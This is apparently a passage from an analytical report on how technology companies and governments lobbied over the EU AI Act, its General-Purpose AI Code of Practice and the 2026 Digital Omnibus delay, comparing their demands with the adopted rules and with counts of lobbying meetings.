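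By then, European businesses had joined the campaign. In June 2023, executives of about 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would bring disproportionate costs and legal risks, and widen the productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser to the start-up Mistral AI, helped initiate the letter. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the French authority that polices conflicts of interest had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government.

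Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications, not the underlying models. Both companies had access to the heads of their governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy told the other member states that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this. With European elections due in June 2024, a long deadlock could have kept the whole law from passing.

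The compromise put stricter duties on models trained with computation above a threshold. Wang reports that a draft of 20 November set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and that the final negotiations lowered it to 10²⁵. (Wang describes these as operations per second, but the law counts all the operations used to train a model.) A lower threshold covers more models, so the last change went against the companies.

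The law as adopted requires every maker of general-purpose AI to document its model and explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. The law presumes that models above the threshold pose "systemic risk", and their makers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

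Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for Big Tech, because most of Parliament's binding obligations had been dropped and, in its view, only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold in March 2024. The second reason is now weaker, because the threshold is fixed and developers have since trained many more models above it.

### Letting companies classify their own systems

Companies were more successful in a second dispute, over the list of high-risk uses. The Commission's proposal automatically classified any system for a listed use, such as employment or education, as high-risk. Uber complained that this covered all AI in employment without a case-by-case assessment, and Snap objected to including systems that sort people by biometric data.

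In June 2023, Parliament proposed that a company that believed its system posed no significant risk could notify the authorities that the high-risk rules did not apply. Microsoft welcomed this but wanted companies to keep the assessment themselves and show it only on request. In the trilogues, the Commission then proposed a "filter", a set of conditions under which a company could declare its own system harmless.

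More than a hundred civil society organisations objected that a company could now decide whether the law applied to it. Parliament's legal service warned that the filter gave companies wide discretion and seemed to contradict the purpose of the Act. The negotiators adjusted the text and agreed in principle on the filter in late October.

There is a reasonable case for some filter, since a program that sorts job applications by date hardly needs the same scrutiny as one that ranks the candidates, even though both are used in recruitment. The law as adopted exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. A company that uses the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. Microsoft therefore got the arrangement it wanted, except that registration makes it possible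 to see who has used the exemption.

### Demands and results

The table compares the main demands with the law as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Who made it | What the law did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties on makers of general-purpose AI | Google, Microsoft and BSA in 2022; Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023 | Gave all makers at least some duties | Refused |
| Voluntary codes instead of binding rules for foundation models | France, Germany, Italy | Made the duties binding | Refused |
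| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Google | Created a separate category | Granted |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Gave these models extra duties, but others have some too | Partly granted |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft | Required tests of the most powerful models, which makers may run themselves | Granted |
| Transparency rules for images, audio and video only | Google, Microsoft | Covered chatbots and generated text as well | Refused |
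| No reports on environmental impact | Google, Meta | Required makers to document energy use | Partly granted |
| Exemptions for open-source models | LAION, GitHub, Hugging Face | Lifted some duties, except for models with systemic risk | Partly granted |
| Self-assessment of high-risk systems | Microsoft and others | Allowed it under conditions, with registration | Largely granted |
| High-risk status for all systems with undetermined uses | The Greens and the Left | Left it out | Refused |

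No company got everything it wanted, and the most far-reaching demands on both sides failed. The companies did best on procedural questions, such as who checks a model and who decides that a system is high-risk. Those questions attract less public attention than whether to regulate ChatGPT, but they largely determine how strict a law is in practice.

### Did lobbying cause the changes?

A match between a demand and the law does not prove that the demand caused the change, just as a meeting does not prove influence. Parliament dropped the amendment that OpenAI had opposed, but Google, Microsoft, BSA, the US government and many centre-right and liberal MEPs had also argued against similar rules, so OpenAI may have made no difference. Google and Meta did not respond when Schyns asked about their lobbying, and Microsoft said it could not accommodate the request.

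France is the case that most suggests lobbying had an effect. Its government wrote the Council's strictest draft in 2022, then led the resistance to binding rules in 2023. Between the two, Mistral launched and Cédric O went to work for it. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, attended Mistral's dinner with Macron and later wrote that the state had announced something the week after he said it.

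But ChatGPT had also appeared in between, and the French government wanted a national AI industry for its own reasons. It was looking for a European rival to OpenAI and needed little persuading that strict rules would hurt one. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral. It is hard to say whether Mistral changed the government's mind or gave it a good argument for what it already wanted.

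Wang credits Mistral and Aleph Alpha with more influence than the big American tech companies and tests three explanations for this. The first, that the start-ups had privileged access to their own governments, fits the timing. The second, that they used different arguments or tactics, fails because both groups warned that regulation would damage European competitiveness. Wang has only indirect evidence for the third, that governments found local companies more credible.

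The first explanation depends on incomplete records. Wang found few signs that American companies lobbied national governments directly, but most governments did not have to publish such contacts. The papers from Sweden show that Google, Microsoft and Meta wrote to member states throughout the trilogues. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and colleagues, 2024) found that direct contact with national governments was an important part of large platforms' strategy on the Digital Services Act.

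It is also unclear whether the start-ups got more of what they wanted. The adopted law, with its extra tier for models above a computing threshold, is closer to Microsoft's October 2023 paper than to Mistral and Aleph Alpha's demand that models stay unregulated. Still, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final law "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine after significant late improvements.

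In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing it for them. That would fit a secret arrangement, but it would also fit the companies saving effort because Mistral was already making their case.

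Statistical research gives some evidence that access helps in general. Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success?*, studied 482 regulations that the Commission adopted on its own between 2015 and 2023. The Commission publishes a draft of each and invites comments, and Logeart checked whether the changes in the final text matched what commenters had asked for. Among similar comments on the same regulation, those from organisations with access to top officials were 25% more likely to succeed. Contact with the Commission's presidency or heads of department accounted for the effect.

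Logeart also used the 2019 change of Commission to look for the reason, and found signs that personal connections mattered more than the information lobbyists supplied. The study is a preliminary draft, and matching similar comments cannot rule out every hidden difference between the organisations. The rules it covers are technical and need no vote in Parliament or the Council. With a disputed law like the AI Act, any one lobbyist faces more opponents and any one official has less control, so the effect could well be smaller.

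The most direct evidence of influence on the AI Act comes from Germany. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted to the government that the Act should regulate applications, not models. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the government adopted this position, and according to Wang, ministers considered the company's arguments one by one. The government then defended the position in the Council until the last weeks of the negotiations, but it lost.

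## Who shaped the Code of Practice and the delay of the AI Act's rules?

After the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, the lobbying shifted to how and when companies would have to comply with it. Model makers had better access than anyone else to the drafting of the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to the rules for general-purpose AI, and its third draft met several of their demands. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. Companies had campaigned for a delay, but the technical standards they needed in order to comply were also late.

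### Drafting the Code

The Code sets out much of the detail of what makers of general-purpose AI must do under the Act. Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

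This gave the big model makers leverage, because a Code without their signatures would have had little effect. In early 2025 Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

The Commission appointed 13 experts, who began drafting the Code in September 2024. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that about 1,000 participants could give feedback. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that nearly 400 organisations won approval to take part. The investigation draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, and most of its findings could not have come from meeting records.

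The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the Code, held separate workshops where model makers could talk to the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral also took part. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They sent in questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

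Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the workshops held only for model makers. The Act itself gives the Commission a better defence, because it lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise for this reason. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

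*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One contractor, the French firm Wavestone, was helping Microsoft sell its Copilot assistant to French companies. Accenture, a partner of several American model makers, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third was the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose paying members included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business.

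According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments for the drafters. Biased summaries could have affected the Code, but nobody has shown that any were biased. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

### Discrimination drops down the list

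The second draft of the Code listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that makers of the most powerful models would have to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft asked for this risk to be made optional, and used identical wording in the papers they sent to member states. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. Makers would need to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

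The draft changed exactly as the two rivals wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory takes their identical wording as a sign that they coordinated their positions. They may have done so directly, or both may have copied a trade association's text.

The legal argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a small, simple model can discriminate too. But when thousands of businesses build on one biased model, they all inherit its bias, which is a good reason to make its maker check for bias. Van der Geest objected that the third draft let companies decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

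In the final Code of July 2025, Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had gained in March. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives discrimination as an example.

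A day after the Code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By early August, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

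### Copyright

The copyright chapter provoked more resistance than any other part of the Code. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper to the Swedish government. Companies train their models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Since 2019, EU law has allowed them to copy works for this kind of analysis if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. But an author can hardly enforce an opt-out without knowing which companies' models contain the work.

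In April 2023, 42 German associations and trade unions representing more than 140,000 authors and performers called for stricter rules on systems like ChatGPT. Parliament's position of June 2023 required makers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed this requirement in the trilogues.

The companies lost on the principle. The Act requires every maker of general-purpose AI to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, copyrighted or not, and to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs. But it left the form of the summary to a Commission template and the contents of the policy largely to the Code, so both sides had to fight again over the details.

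The early drafts of the Code would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Google and Microsoft argued that this would reverse the burden of proof, because companies would have to prove their innocence before anyone had shown an infringement. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council thought the existing burden was unfair: "they never asked, and now we have to prove they used it."

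Under the third draft, companies had only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets, and the final Code dropped even that commitment. However, the drafters moved back towards the authors' position on model output. The third draft had replaced a prohibition on infringing uses with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Under the final Code, signatories must install proportionate safeguards to prevent such output and must forbid infringing uses in their terms.

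Signatories must also keep their web crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. This rule covers only what a company's own crawlers collect. If the company gets pirated books in a dataset that someone else compiled, ordinary copyright law still applies, but the Code adds little.

The Commission published its template two weeks after the Code. Companies use it to name their main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken (smaller companies may list fewer). A newspaper with a large website could find itself on the list, but a novelist whose book is one of millions in a dataset could not. Nina George, the honorary president of the European Writers Council, had asked for disclosure title by title. At the end of July 2025, a coalition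 of European creators' and publishers' organisations rejected the Code and the template as inadequate.

### The campaign for a delay

By then, companies were asking for more time as well as softer rules, and the US government supported them. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to European taxes or fines on American tech companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code and, according to Bloomberg, to argue for pausing the Act.

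European companies also wanted a pause. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year postponement of the main duties, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The European Commission said there would be no pause, but on 19 November it proposed one for the high-risk rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal was the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also loosen data protection law.

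The official reason for the delay was that the support that companies needed, such as technical standards, was not ready. A standard sets out in detail how to test, for example, the accuracy of a recruitment tool, and a company that follows it can presume it complies with the law. Without standards, each company would have to work out for itself what the Act demands. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same explanation. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

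Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) offers another explanation. It compares eight proposed changes with the demands of technology companies and their associations, taken mostly from submissions to the Commission's consultation. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven close matches. The exception is a change to the rules on automated decisions, which the analysis attributes mainly to insurers. Only three of the eight changes concern the AI Act.

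The first change is the delay. DigitalEurope and CCIA, another trade association with Big Tech members, had asked for the rules to wait until at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. Second, the Commission proposed that companies using the "filter" should no longer have to register their systems in the EU database. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, had both asked for this. The third change would let companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in any AI system. The Act had allowed this only for high-risk systems. Google had proposed almost exactly the same change.

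The comparison is weakest on the delay, because late standards would have been a problem without any lobbying. It is stronger on registration, because filling in a database entry does not depend on standards. The Commission said its aim there was to reduce paperwork, which companies of every size had reason to support.

European industry had further reasons to want deregulation. *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026) reports that Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a group in June 2026 to press for faster deregulation and looser merger policy, so that Europe could build large companies before the United States and China pulled further ahead. These firms compete with American companies in some markets, but they wanted much the same pace of deregulation.

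### What the EU finally adopted

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the new dates.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
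| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will last much longer for some systems, because the high-risk rules apply to systems already on sale only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the rules. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

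The companies did not get the link to standards they had asked for. The Commission had proposed starting the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the Council instead made those dates the fixed start. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or win another postponement. Meta did not get its general pause either, as the duties for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025.

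The lawmakers kept the registration duty that the Commission had wanted to delete, but they shortened the form. Companies no longer have to summarise why they consider a system harmless or say in which countries they sell it. The public can still see that a company has used the exemption and which condition it relies on, but only authorities that ask for the reasoning will see it.

Google's proposal on sensitive data largely became law. The adopted text allows companies to process sensitive data for any AI system or model, but only where "strictly necessary" to correct serious bias. For high-risk systems, the Commission had written "necessary". Companies must show that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had warned of sensitive data being used "to train AI", which overstates what this provision permits.

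The law also helped manufacturers by moving AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into machinery law, where the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. Other changes went against AI companies. The AI Office gained powers to inspect and fine more of them, and from 2 December 2026 the law bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

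### Meetings since 2024

Officials and MEPs have disclosed far more meetings in these years than during the original negotiations, partly because more of them are required to. But most of the widely quoted totals cover all of a company's lobbying, not just its lobbying on the AI Act.

| Source of count | Period | Result | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity Watch EU | December 2024 to early April 2025 | 492 of 5,813 Commission meetings | Digital policy, including AI |
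| Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl | January to June 2025 | 146 Commission and 232 MEP meetings with five companies | All |
| Financial Times | June 2024 to autumn 2026 | Google 302, Apple 257, Amazon 239, with MEPs and the Commission | All |

The five companies in the second count are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon had the most meetings with senior Commission staff (43), as 9to5Mac reports. Meta had the most with MEPs (63), according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025). The companies' figures add up to 170 and 240, more than the totals, presumably because some meetings involved several of them. AI was the most lobbied topic of the period, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

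The Financial Times compared the Transparency Register with meeting records from both institutions, and calls its results estimates because it found errors and gaps in those records. No European company had as many meetings as Google, Apple or Amazon. But *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) also reports 431 meetings for the environmental group WWF and 410 for Transport & Environment, so a ranking of individual organisations is a poor guide to the balance between business and campaigners. Business accounted for more than 63% of all meetings with registered organisations. Of Google's 302 meetings, 22 concerned the Digital Omnibus, and some of those may have been about data protection instead of the AI Act.

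Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times in the current Parliament, up from once in the previous one, and that the Digital Omnibus was a priority in those meetings. These figures probably overstate the increase, because most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings until near the end of the previous term. Still, four such meetings in one week of December 2025, most of them mentioning the Omnibus, show that Meta was seeking far-right MEPs' support soon after the proposal appeared.

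The records also show that specialist AI developers have quickly established themselves in Brussels. OpenAI first appeared among the top AI lobbyists in Parliament in 2023. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most Commission meetings since the start of 2025, according to an analysis by the Dutch outlet Emerce, summarised in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). Commission managers may now meet only registered lobbyists, so both companies should be in the Transparency Register.

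Emerce's ranking covers meetings on all subjects and omits Google and Amazon, probably because they register European addresses. Airbus and Volkswagen head the list of European companies with the most meetings, which does not include Mistral. Mistral has had other access to decision-makers, including through the Code's workshops for model makers and the new group of European technology companies.
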